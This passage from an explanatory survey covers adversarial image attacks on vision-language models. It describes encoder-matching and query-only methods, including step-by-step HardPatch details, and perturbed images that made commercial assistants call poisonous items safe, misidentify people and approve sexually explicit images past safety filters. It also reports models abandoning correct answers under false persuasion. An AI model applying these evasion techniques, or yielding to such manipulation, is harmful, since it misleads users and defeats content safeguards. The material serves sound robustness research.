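where the weight $w_k$ is larger for pictures that fit the caption better. They also match the vectors in the encoder's intermediate layers, because an attack that matches only the final vector can depend too much on the particular surrogate. This is a targeted attack for black-box victims, and they report that it beats earlier methods on both open and commercial models.

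Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models through each model's own encoder, which is easier for the attacker because the images do not have to transfer. The targeted attack minimised the mean squared difference between the altered image's vector and the target's, while the untargeted attack maximised the difference from the original's vector. They drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target photographs, ran 50 steps on each, and had a separate language model judge whether the descriptions matched. Their budgets ranged from 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255) to 0.20 (51/255).

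| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM 7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Even an attacker who has the right encoder can destroy a model's description much more easily than replace it with a chosen one. The targeted task is hard when the original and target are paired at random, because the attacker may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A real attacker can choose an easier pair. In one example, Zini and colleagues made Granite-Vision describe a military tank as an ambulance.

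Phi-3.5-Vision looks almost immune to targeted attacks in this table, but probably more because the attacks used encoder matching than because the model is robust. The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, which works through the whole model, made the closely related Phi-3 output chosen sentences about 89% of the time. A low success rate for encoder matching is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who has all of its weights.

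Encoder matching has the advantage of needing less computation than an attack through the full model. The encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the four models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per image, whereas a full-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. This comparison may overstate the difference, because a better optimiser can make full-model attacks succeed in a few dozen steps, as it did on Phi-3.

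### Attacks that use only the model's replies

An attacker without any weights or surrogate can still learn from the answers. HardPatch, the attack that Ai and colleagues propose, works this way, in targeted and untargeted versions:

1. Divide the image into 49 rectangles and blank out each in turn. The rectangle whose removal changes the model's reply the most is the most sensitive.
2. Fill that rectangle with random noise.
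3. Try 200 random variations of the noise. Average those that bring the reply closer to the target text, and move the noise in that direction.
4. Repeat for up to 100 steps. If the reply is still not close enough, add the next most sensitive rectangle, up to a maximum of four.

They measured closeness with a text encoder, as Zhao and colleagues had, and stopped a targeted attack once the similarity passed 0.8. With "Unknown" as the target text, the average similarity for four open models was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the task and the photographs, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for unaltered images. The averages for two closed models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, were 0.76 and 0.77, just below 0.8.

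Ai and colleagues also report a success rate of 81% with 150 queries, compared with 91% for PGD with full access to the weights. The query count seems inconsistent with their settings, since blanking 49 rectangles and trying 200 variations once takes 249 queries. If the attack ran for all 100 steps, it would need about 20,000 queries per rectangle, which a commercial provider might notice.

The choice of targets also limits the result. The targets were "Unknown", "I am sorry", "I do not know", "I cannot answer" and "Bomb", and only "Bomb" names something a picture could show. HardPatch is therefore better evidence that an attacker with no inside knowledge can make a model give a non-answer about an image than that they can make it describe a scene of their choosing.

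## What happens when such images are shown to deployed assistants?

Commercial assistants often describe the attacker's target instead of the picture the user sees, and they sound as confident as usual. Zhang and colleagues, the ETH Zurich team that disguised an acne drug as a pregnancy supplement, presented the evidence at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They altered their images by encoder matching on public CLIP models, without inside knowledge of the assistants. They call the threat AI authority laundering, because the attacker passes off a falsehood as the honest judgement of a system that people trust.

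### Three parties and two conditions

The threat model involves an adversary, a deployed VLM and an observer. The adversary supplies the image and sometimes writes the prompt. The observer is whoever has to accept the result, usually a person reading the conversation.

An attack succeeds only if the response serves the adversary's aim and the observer cannot tell the conversation from a reference conversation that the adversary has chosen, usually a normal exchange about a normal picture.

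In one example, a user of the social network X recommends foraging for mushrooms and attaches a photograph of a deadly death cap. Zhang and colleagues had altered the photograph to match an edible oyster mushroom. Grok, the assistant built into X, confirmed the recommendation when another user asked it to. The adversary is the person who posts the photograph, and the observer is the user who asks Grok. Grok's answer meets the first condition, and the second depends on whether the observer notices anything odd about the picture.

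Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority that an attacker can exploit. A model has epistemic authority when people believe its output. It has compliance authority when a platform treats its compliance with a request as a sign that the content is acceptable. They study three families of attack on epistemic authority and one on compliance authority.

| Attack | Authority | What the adversary wants | Who observes |
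|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative manipulation | Epistemic | A false or dangerous claim | The user reading the answer |
| Identity manipulation | Epistemic | A false claim about a particular person | The user, who expects an ordinary picture of someone |
| Commercial fraud | Epistemic | A recommendation for a chosen product | An auditor who may later inspect the product photo |
| Evasion of safety filters | Compliance | Content that the model should refuse to process or generate | The attacker or other users, who must still recognise the forbidden content |

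The second condition is reversed in the last row, where only the model should miss that the content breaks the rules.

### An attacker who controls what the model perceives

Before building any images, Zhang and colleagues plan each attack for the ideal attacker described earlier, which they call the perception oracle. This attacker chooses a source image for the observer to see, a target for the model to perceive and, in some settings, the prompt. The model then answers honestly about the target, so the attacker must find a combination of source, target and prompt for which an honest answer causes harm.

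If the oracle attacker cannot get a particular answer from the model, no altered image can get it by changing what the model perceives.

The false report of Elon Musk's death, described earlier, illustrates the limit. If an honest user asks who died today, Grok finds nothing to corroborate the news and rejects it, and no other target would help the attacker. If the attacker writes the prompt and asks "who is it?", Grok names Musk without claiming that anyone died. The claim of death comes from the attacker's headline about a dead billionaire, which only the readers see.

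So an attacker who cannot write the prompt is mostly limited to falsehoods that follow from misreading the picture, such as misidentifying a mushroom or medicine. False claims about current events are harder to induce, at least when the assistant can look them up.

Real attackers can only approximate the oracle. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps of PGD per image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless they state otherwise. Five of the six main models they tested came out between February and April 2026, and the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, came out a year earlier.

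### Real events judged fake

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events: the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the atomic bombings of Japan, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau, Japan's surrender in 1945, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the state funeral of Shinzo Abe and the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. They altered each photograph to match CLIP's vector for the phrase "fake news" and asked each of six models five times whether it was authentic. GPT-4o-mini sorted the resulting 40 answers per model.

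| Model | Judged fake | Answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | 40 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 27 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 15 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the attack fooled every model except Claude in the majority of cases, but in their table it fooled Qwen just under half the time. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five attempts. The Gemini in this table is an image-generation model, not the Gemini 3.1 Pro that recognised the acne drug.

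The paper gives no rates for the unaltered photographs, so the attack's contribution is uncertain. Assistants also misjudge what is real without an attack. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave it misinformation. A month later, Grok repeatedly called a doctored photograph of Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Current models would probably seldom call the original moon landing photograph a fake, but a few such errors would matter for a model that scores 37.5%.

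A more serious problem is that the photographs had in fact been altered. Asked whether the event in the moon landing picture was real or fabricated, ChatGPT replied that the image "appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo". This is an accurate description of the file, though it is the wrong answer about the event. Zhang and colleagues define success in one place as calling the event fake and in another as calling the image fake, and only the first is clearly misinformation. The models may have been responding to the noise itself or to the phrase "fake news", which was the target of the alteration. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by altering the same photographs just as much towards an unrelated target, such as a vase. If the models still called them fake, the noise would be responsible.

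### Dangerous advice

The medical examples don't have this ambiguity, because a model that merely noticed noise would have no reason to call a dangerous drug safe. As described earlier, five of the six models did so in all five attempts with the acne drug Roaccutane. Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse, altering a photograph of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to match Roaccutane. Grok 4.2 then warned that the drug could cause severe birth defects, although doctors generally consider Tylenol safe in pregnancy. The researchers also altered a photograph of a pufferfish, which contains a poison that can kill within six hours, to match a rockfish. Grok recommended cooking the fish at home and supplied a recipe.

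These are individual examples, and their prompts sometimes made the attack easier. The question to ChatGPT about Roaccutane included the instruction "just give me the bottom line, no need for explanations". When Zhang and colleagues asked Grok an open question about the Tylenol picture, it gave the false warning but also discussed Roaccutane by name, which would puzzle anyone holding a box of Tylenol. Grok left out the name when told to answer in a single sentence. An attacker who writes the prompt can add this instruction, but an honest user may well ask for an explanation and discover the mistake.

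### One celebrity taken for another

In the largest test of misidentification, Zhang and colleagues used photographs of ten celebrities, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan, Taylor Swift and Shah Rukh Khan. They altered each photograph to match each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images, and asked four models who was in each one.

| Model | Did not name the real person (untargeted success) | Named the chosen person (targeted success) |
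|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The targeted rates are convincing even without a test on unaltered photographs, because a model would rarely mistake Jackie Chan for one particular other celebrity by chance. The untargeted rates need that test more, because they count every failure to recognise someone, including any that would have happened without the attack.

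The success rate of targeted attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues report that at 4/255, no model named the chosen person more than about 9% of the time, while at 16/255, the rates were between 56% and 78%. More computation helped less than a larger budget. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 steps, and Gemini's rate fell from 29% after 10,000 steps to 22% after 15,000.

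The attack's success rate also varied by pair. Averaged over the four models, it made a model mistake one man for another 52% of the time, one woman for another 48%, a woman for a man 40%, and a man for a woman 23%. Zhang and colleagues also found low rates for pairs that involved Black celebrities, but they treat this as preliminary because each ethnic group had only two or three people. Differences in pose, camera angle and skin tone could explain some of the low rates. A real attacker could choose a pair in similar poses, whereas the experiment had to use every combination.

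GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because Zhang and colleagues excluded them for refusing to identify people in images. But the two models did not always refuse. In one experiment, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an arrest for drug dealing so that it matched a picture of Musk, and asked who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen named Musk five times out of five, GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name anyone, and Gemini and Llama recognised neither Musk nor the real suspect. The second article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him in the title. This time GPT-5.4, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemini named Musk in every attempt, and only Llama gave the right name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 and Claude had refused earlier because of the drug-dealing story, rather than because of a general rule against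 naming people.

Looking the picture up online may not expose the error. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Trump to match Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. Searching for the text works better. When they asked the model what the article said about the person, it read the headline, found the full article online and gave the correct name.

### Product recommendations

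In the shopping experiments, every model recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch, but switched to the $50 watch after Zhang and colleagues altered its photograph to match a Rolex. They also put a picture of a candy watch, disguised as an Apple Watch, into a page of Amazon search results. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors.

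An attacker can also target a competitor's product. All six models initially preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung watch. When Zhang and colleagues altered the Apple picture to resemble a candy watch, with a budget of only 4/255, most of the models switched to the Samsung, though a figure caption in the paper says that all of them did. The same budget almost never made a model name a chosen celebrity. The difference makes sense, because making an expensive watch look cheap is enough to change a recommendation, even if the model doesn't perceive the exact target.

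These tests cover only a few products, so they don't show how often altered pictures would change a model's choice in online shopping generally. But they are better evidence of an effect than the historical photographs, because each model reversed a choice it had made with the unaltered pictures.

### How a filter approves a forbidden picture

Zhang and colleagues selected ten sexually explicit images. Two commercial detectors flagged all of them with more than 98% confidence on average, and three image-generating assistants refused to turn any of them into a cartoon. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each image, one to match each of five pictures of dolls and five of teddy bears. Both detectors classified the 100 altered images as neutral, with about 91% confidence on average, and the assistants accepted most of the requests.

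They ran two similar experiments, each with 100 altered images. Grok's image generator accepted requests to remove clothing from pictures of men but refused them for women, so they altered AI-generated pictures of women to match pictures of men. Google's generator refused to edit pictures of public figures, so they altered photographs of ten celebrities to match AI-generated faces and asked for an image of the person smoking a cigar by a pool.

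| Request | Model | Accepted, original images | Accepted, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of an explicit image, disguised as a doll | Grok Imagine | 0% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.4 Image 2 | 0% | 96% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0% | 94% |
| Cartoon of an explicit image, disguised as a teddy bear | Grok Imagine | 0% | 84% |
| | GPT-5.4 Image 2 | 0% | 92% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0% | 70% |
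| Removing clothing from a woman, disguised as a man | Grok Imagine | 0% | 81% |
| New image of a public figure, disguised as an unknown person | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0% | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues inspected the cartoons and found that they kept the explicit content instead of showing a doll. They think this happened because two parts of the system use the image differently. The part that decides whether to accept the request probably relies on the image's vector, which the attack has moved towards the doll, while the part that generates the new picture follows the visible content, which has hardly changed. This explanation fits the results, but they could not look inside these closed systems to confirm it.

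In the other two experiments, they inspected a random 15% of the generated images. Grok had edited the original women and not replaced them with men. Most images of public figures showed the right person, but some showed only a resemblance, so the attacker gets a usable picture somewhat less than 86% of the time.

These are the strongest results in the paper. Every request failed with the original images, so the alteration caused the change. Noise in the uploaded picture matters much less here than in the other attacks, because the person uploading it already knows what it shows and only wants the output.

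### Is the model still aligned?

Zhang and colleagues say that their attacks never break a model's alignment, meaning its trained disposition to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model responds honestly and within its rules to what it perceives, such as the pregnancy supplement or the doll. They add that the attacks depend on alignment, because nobody would believe a model known for lying, and a platform would not rely on a model that accepts anything.

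The distinction helps identify what needs fixing. Zhang and colleagues call alignment-based defences irrelevant because firmer refusals would not correct a misperception. This goes slightly too far, since a rule against a whole kind of answer can limit the harm, although it also blocks correct answers. In the drug-dealing test, GPT-5.4 and Claude avoided slandering Musk because they declined to name anyone, which did not require them to see the picture correctly.

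Honesty could also include expressing uncertainty about an image. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated image of a woman and a copy they had altered to match a man. Claude described two people of different genders, and ChatGPT and Grok 4.2 also failed to recognise that the images showed the same person. Yet when the researchers asked which image had been manipulated, all three picked the right one and pointed to the noise. The noise was evidence of tampering, but the models had not used it to qualify their first answers.

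### How far the results go

Attacks work much less well on images with prominent text. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It succeeded only when they altered the whole screenshot. Attacks on images of medicine boxes required the larger perturbation budget of 32/255. Even when these attacks succeeded, the models often mentioned the original text in their answers.

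The researchers also chose their sources and targets by hand. They say they picked the case studies to show a range of outcomes and did not cherry-pick successes. The tests on 90 or 100 images support this, since they cover every combination of the chosen pictures. The single conversations with Grok about mushrooms, fish and Tylenol show only that such failures can happen.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can test images privately and post only one that works. Suppose an attack on Gemini has a 22% chance of producing the chosen name. If attempts were independent, at least one of four images would succeed 63% of the time. Attempts on the same model are probably not fully independent, but choosing the best of several images would still help the attacker.

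However, the rates mostly measure only the first of the two conditions for success. Zhang and colleagues report no test with human viewers, so nobody knows how often people would miss the changes. They concede that even budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave visible patterns, especially in high-resolution images, and that attentive users might spot them. For attacks on honest users, the share of attempts that meet both conditions could therefore be lower than the published rates. But the researchers made no special effort to hide the patterns, and misinformation can spread even if only some readers believe it. An experiment that mixed the altered pictures with ordinary compressed photographs, and didn't warn viewers, would help show how often people notice the changes.

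Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no response when they published the paper in May. xAI released Grok 4.2 two weeks after the report, and 39 of 40 answers from the new version described real events as fake.

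## What does a generalisation test show, and when is it an attack?

A generalisation test estimates how often a model makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed to fool it, whereas an attack shows that someone who wants a mistake can cause one. The same foggy photograph could appear in either. In a generalisation test, a 20% failure rate would estimate how often the model misreads such photographs, while in an attack it would be the share of attempts that succeeded.

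### Average error and worst-case error

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the two averages given earlier are error rates. Average error is the share of unfamiliar images that the model gets wrong, and worst-case error is the share of images that an attacker can make it get wrong within the perturbation budget.

Suppose a model recognises the car in 950 of 1,000 clear photographs and 800 of 1,000 foggy ones, and that for 980 of the clear photographs, PGD with a budget of 8/255 finds a version that the model gets wrong. The model's error rate in fog is 20%, plus or minus about 2.5 points of sampling error. Its worst-case error rate within the PGD budget is at least 98%, and a better attack could only raise that figure. Neither error rate sets a bound on the other, because fog changes pixels by far more than 8/255 and no weather produces the pattern that PGD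 finds.

Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. As in the earlier example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. After a million trials without a failure, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That rate may be low enough for ordinary use, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the rare inputs that fail.

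Average error depends on which unfamiliar images the test contains, and for VLMs it is hard to know which images are unfamiliar. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which test images can be out-of-distribution (OOD). In a semantic shift, the test contains kinds of object that the training data lacked. In a covariate shift, the objects are familiar but look different, such as cars in fog. The distribution of images changes, $P_{\text{tr}}(x) \neq P_{\text{te}}(x)$, while the correct label for any given image stays the same, $P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{te}}(y \mid x)$. But most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it already contained cars in fog.

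Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by using models that, like CLIP, score how well a picture matches a phrase. They collect objects that these models score poorly, mainly objects incidental to the scene and familiar things in unusual forms, and have people check the results. This gives about 40,000 yes/no questions, and the ten VLMs they tested did notably worse on them than on ordinary questions. Because the questions were selected to be hard, the error rate on them does not measure how often the VLMs would err on images that users encounter.

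### The tests of 2023

Tu and colleagues built two OOD tests, each with a harder variant. OODCV-VQA uses photographs in which an object has an unusual pose, shape or texture, appears in an unusual context or weather, or is partly hidden. The questions are about whether an object is present or how many there are. The harder variant adds a counterfactual clause to the questions, such as "once the car has been removed from the scene".

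Of the 20 open models, 16 answered more than 95% of the plain yes/no questions correctly, and the other four were all versions of MiniGPT-4. Adding the extra clause lowered accuracy on yes/no questions by an average of 33.2 points. Tu and colleagues conclude that the models handled unusual images well but unusual text badly.

The answer key weakens this conclusion. The right answer was "yes" to every plain yes/no question and "no" to every question with a counterfactual clause. A model that always said yes would score 100% on the plain questions and 0% on the counterfactual ones, and two of the models scored almost exactly that.

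| Model | Plain question (always "yes") | With the clause (always "no") | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 100.0% | 2.1% | 51.0% |
| Fuyu | 98.4% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 99.8% | 62.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 95.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 99.8% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Tu and colleagues noticed the tendency to agree in PandaGPT and Fuyu, but it also affects the main results. A score of 95% on questions whose answer is always yes is weak evidence that a model can see, and the fall of 33.2 points reflects both trouble with hypothetical questions and the tendency to agree. The counting questions avoid this problem, and scores on them are lower. Qwen-VL-Chat, the best open model on the plain version, counted correctly 65.6% of the time on that version and 34.4% with the extra clause.

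Sketchy-VQA tests whether a model can tell if a named object appears in a drawing made of a few lines. It uses 2,000 drawings of 50 common objects, such as chairs and horses, and its harder variant uses rarer objects, such as hourglasses and trombones. The models often failed even on drawings of common objects, and their average F1 score, which counts both missed objects and false alarms, was 4.4 points lower on the rarer ones.

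Tu and colleagues tested GPT-4V only on questions that all four versions of InstructBLIP had answered incorrectly, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the other models. Even on these questions, it answered 100% of the plain yes/no questions correctly and 96.7% of those with a counterfactual clause.

### Tests on newer models

Many later tests use pictures that contradict what a model has probably learned. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. The models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time, and about 75% of their answers gave the usual number. Five models also answered the question "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right for every original picture and for 25.11% of the altered ones. Unlike the counting result, the yes/no result has the same flaw as Tu and colleagues' test, because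 a model that always says yes would get every original right.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) leaves out yes/no questions for this reason. Its 554 pairs of pictures each differ only in one count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six, and each question has four possible answers. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which removes individual slips. When models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They were much more likely to do this when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

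Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, scored 64.6% on the altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average, and warning the models that some images were altered helped about as much.

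Accuracy at counting on altered pictures therefore rose from about 17% in the 2025 test to about 50% in the 2026 test, but the tests aren't the same. Offering four answers to choose from makes little difference, since accuracy was still 46.8% when the models had to give the number themselves. The size of the counts matters more. In *CounterCount*, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, and Alzahrani and colleagues say the earlier benchmark included high counts. Some of the rise is probably real progress, but nobody can tell how much from these two figures.

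*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) also reports a gap on counterintuitive images, in tests of eight models. The closed models did better than the open ones, but their accuracy still fell by about 30% compared with normal images. The eight models include Llama 3.2, from 2024, so the results are less current than the November 2026 publication date suggests.

These pictures are artificial, but exceptions also occur naturally. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 medical images of rare anatomy with 100 of typical anatomy. It asked 25 models and three medical students the same simple questions, such as how many kidneys there were.

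| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% |
| Average of the 25 models | 71% | 28% |

In 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered that there were two. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models chose that answer for only 2.5% of the rare images.

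Other tests keep the content and change how the picture looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of open models on images with 49 kinds of distortion, at several strengths. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. A light frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average on one benchmark, while resampling and warping the image lowered it by up to 34. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models recognise that one image is a rotated copy of another. The models almost never mistook a different image for a rotated copy, but they often missed real ones. Closed models did better, though they failed too. A tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove that the models can't detect the match.

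### What separates a test from an attack

A generalisation test needs no adversary, motive or stealth, so its failure rate estimates ordinary error if the test contains each kind of image about as often as users will meet it. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* deliberately doesn't match those frequencies. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have fused. Among 10,000 unselected patients, about 20 would have one, and a model that got 96% of them wrong would make about 19 errors. Those errors would affect only 0.2% of all patients, but they could be serious for the people affected.

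The risk of attack depends on whether anyone gains from the error, whether that person controls the image, how many attempts they have and whether the victim would notice. A generalisation test measures none of these. Suppose a model misreads 1% of ordinary product photographs. An honest seller who uploads one photograph has a 1% chance of it being misread, but a dishonest seller with 500 photographs to choose from has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that the model misreads, if the errors are independent.

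Natural failures do show attackers where to look, and researchers already use them that way. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) groups typographic attacks with naturally hard photographs as "natural adversarial scenarios". It also discusses a method that uses everyday conditions such as fog and humidity to mislead models. ImageNet-A, a well-known source of hard photographs, contains 7,500 unaltered pictures. It includes only pictures for which ResNet-50, an older image classifier, gave the correct label less than 15% confidence. People recognise about 90% of them. An attacker who wants an innocent-looking picture that fools a model could start with this set.

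A natural failure proves that an attacker can make the model fail in at least one way. But most natural failures are useless to attackers, who need an error that serves their purpose. Miscounting a spider's legs harms nobody, whereas the attack that disguised an acne drug required the model to see one particular kind of product. The number of natural failures is therefore a poor measure of how many would be worth exploiting.

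A good score on a generalisation test also doesn't mean that attacks will fail. LLaVA 1.5 13B had one of the better scores on OODCV-VQA, yet Tu and colleagues' misleading images fooled it 60% of the time at the larger budget. Among the 12 open models that took both tests, those that did better on unusual photographs were fooled somewhat less often, with a rank correlation of −0.40. (A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders.) Fuyu was an exception, with the lowest score on unusual photographs but the second-lowest rate of being fooled. With so few models, this is weak evidence that the two abilities are related, and it isn't enough to calculate one from the other.

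A generalisation test is harder to distinguish from an attack when researchers pick images because a model fails on them, as they did for ImageNet-A. They search for failures as an attacker would, but to measure the error rather than exploit it. ResNet-50 gets almost every image in the set wrong because its failures were used to choose the images, so its score there is not an estimate of its ordinary error. Such a set is still useful for comparing later models that had no part in the selection.

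### False text beside a true picture

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that disguised the acne drug, ran an experiment that could be seen as a test or an attack. They began with 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs, all of which their 11 models had answered correctly. Then they told the models that a wrong answer was right. Each message used insistent repetition, a false argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. For example, a supposed expert in image processing claimed that a bird photographed in flight was sitting because its wings were folded.

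After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Average | Repetition | Emotional appeal | False expertise | False argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 62.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 26.4% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.7% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 58.7% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
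| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it had written the persuasive messages, which might have given it an advantage. GPT-4o was also much less resistant to repetition than to the other styles, so that advantage is probably not the whole explanation.

As a generalisation test, the experiment shows how models handle text that happens to be wrong. Zhang, Ding and colleagues give the example of a scan accompanied by a mistaken summary in the patient's record. Nobody intends to deceive the model in that case, and the average over several kinds of wrong text is a reasonable measure. But few honest mistakes include invented credentials or emotional appeals, so the 48-point drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary errors.

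If the test is treated as an attack, the relevant figure is a model's worst result rather than its average, because an attacker would use whichever style works best on the target. GPT-4o kept 69.9% of its correct answers on average, but an attacker who knew to use repetition would leave it with 26.4% of them. Choosing the most effective style for each of the 11 models lowers their average accuracy from 52% to 34%. This 34% is an upper limit on their worst-case accuracy, because an attacker could also change style from one question to the next.

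The design shares some features with an attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues used the models' natural weaknesses as a guide, arguing for the wrong option that was most plausible to the models on average. They didn't compare this with arguing for an implausible option, so it's unclear how much the choice helped. They also continued for up to four rounds, stopping on each question once the model accepted the wrong answer. But the experiment has no threat model. The false messages are part of the conversation, so they seem to come from the user, who would mainly be deceiving himself. If they came from the caption of someone else's post, the same weakness would let a third party mislead an honest user.

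### Do the scores only track general capability?

If better models automatically do better on a robustness test, a higher score may show only that the model has improved in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in a wide range of safety benchmarks. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and calculated the rank correlation between that accuracy and two robustness scores.

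The correlation with capability was 0.979 for ImageNet-A and −0.418 for resistance to PGD at 8/255. The ImageNet-A figure is well above the correlation of 0.815 that Ren and colleagues cite between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams. For chat models, the correlations between capability and resistance to three kinds of text jailbreak were between −0.28 and −0.43.

A simple explanation for the contrast is that ImageNet-A is a fixed set of pictures, while PGD computes a new image against each model. A better classifier gets more of the fixed pictures right, but under PGD it still faces an attack fitted to its own weaknesses. The classifiers in this part of the analysis had all been trained to resist attacks, which usually lowers accuracy on untouched images. The negative correlation may partly reflect this trade-off, and it doesn't show that capability itself makes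 models easier to attack.

This analysis did not cover VLMs, and newer results on them are less clear-cut. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, the 25 models' scores on typical and rare anatomy were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.04). The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 25.0% on rare anatomy, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored only 25.9%. But accuracy on typical anatomy is an imperfect measure of capability, because a model can score well by giving the textbook answer without using the image, and it would then fail on every rare case. Relying on textbook answers may therefore cancel out the positive correlation that real skill would produce by raising both scores. The *CounterCount* results are also mixed. Within most families of open models, the larger ones did better on altered pictures, but the two closed models did worse than the best open ones.

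Across the 11 models that Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested, those with higher initial accuracy tended to keep more of their correct answers under persuasion, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, so by their standard this would count as substantial, though 11 models are too few for a precise estimate. Zhang, Ding and colleagues write that strong initial capability doesn't necessarily bring robustness to false text. Their main example is a small Qwen model that answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly but kept only 18.3% of its correct answers after four rounds of persuasion.

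Whether a score tracks capability therefore depends on the kind of test. A fixed set of hard but ordinary photographs is likely to get easier as models improve. Pictures that contradict the patterns a model has learned may not, because the same patterns that make the model capable also lead it to the wrong answer. A model could score higher on either kind of fixed test and still be just as easy for an attacker to fool, so a developer who wants to show progress against attackers needs to run the attack again on the new model.

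## How are image jailbreaks defined, and what counts as success?

Researchers largely agree that the attacker in an image jailbreak is the user, but they disagree about what counts as success. One set of replies from Llama 3.2 Vision had a success rate of 88% under one definition and 4% under another.

### An attacker with nobody to deceive

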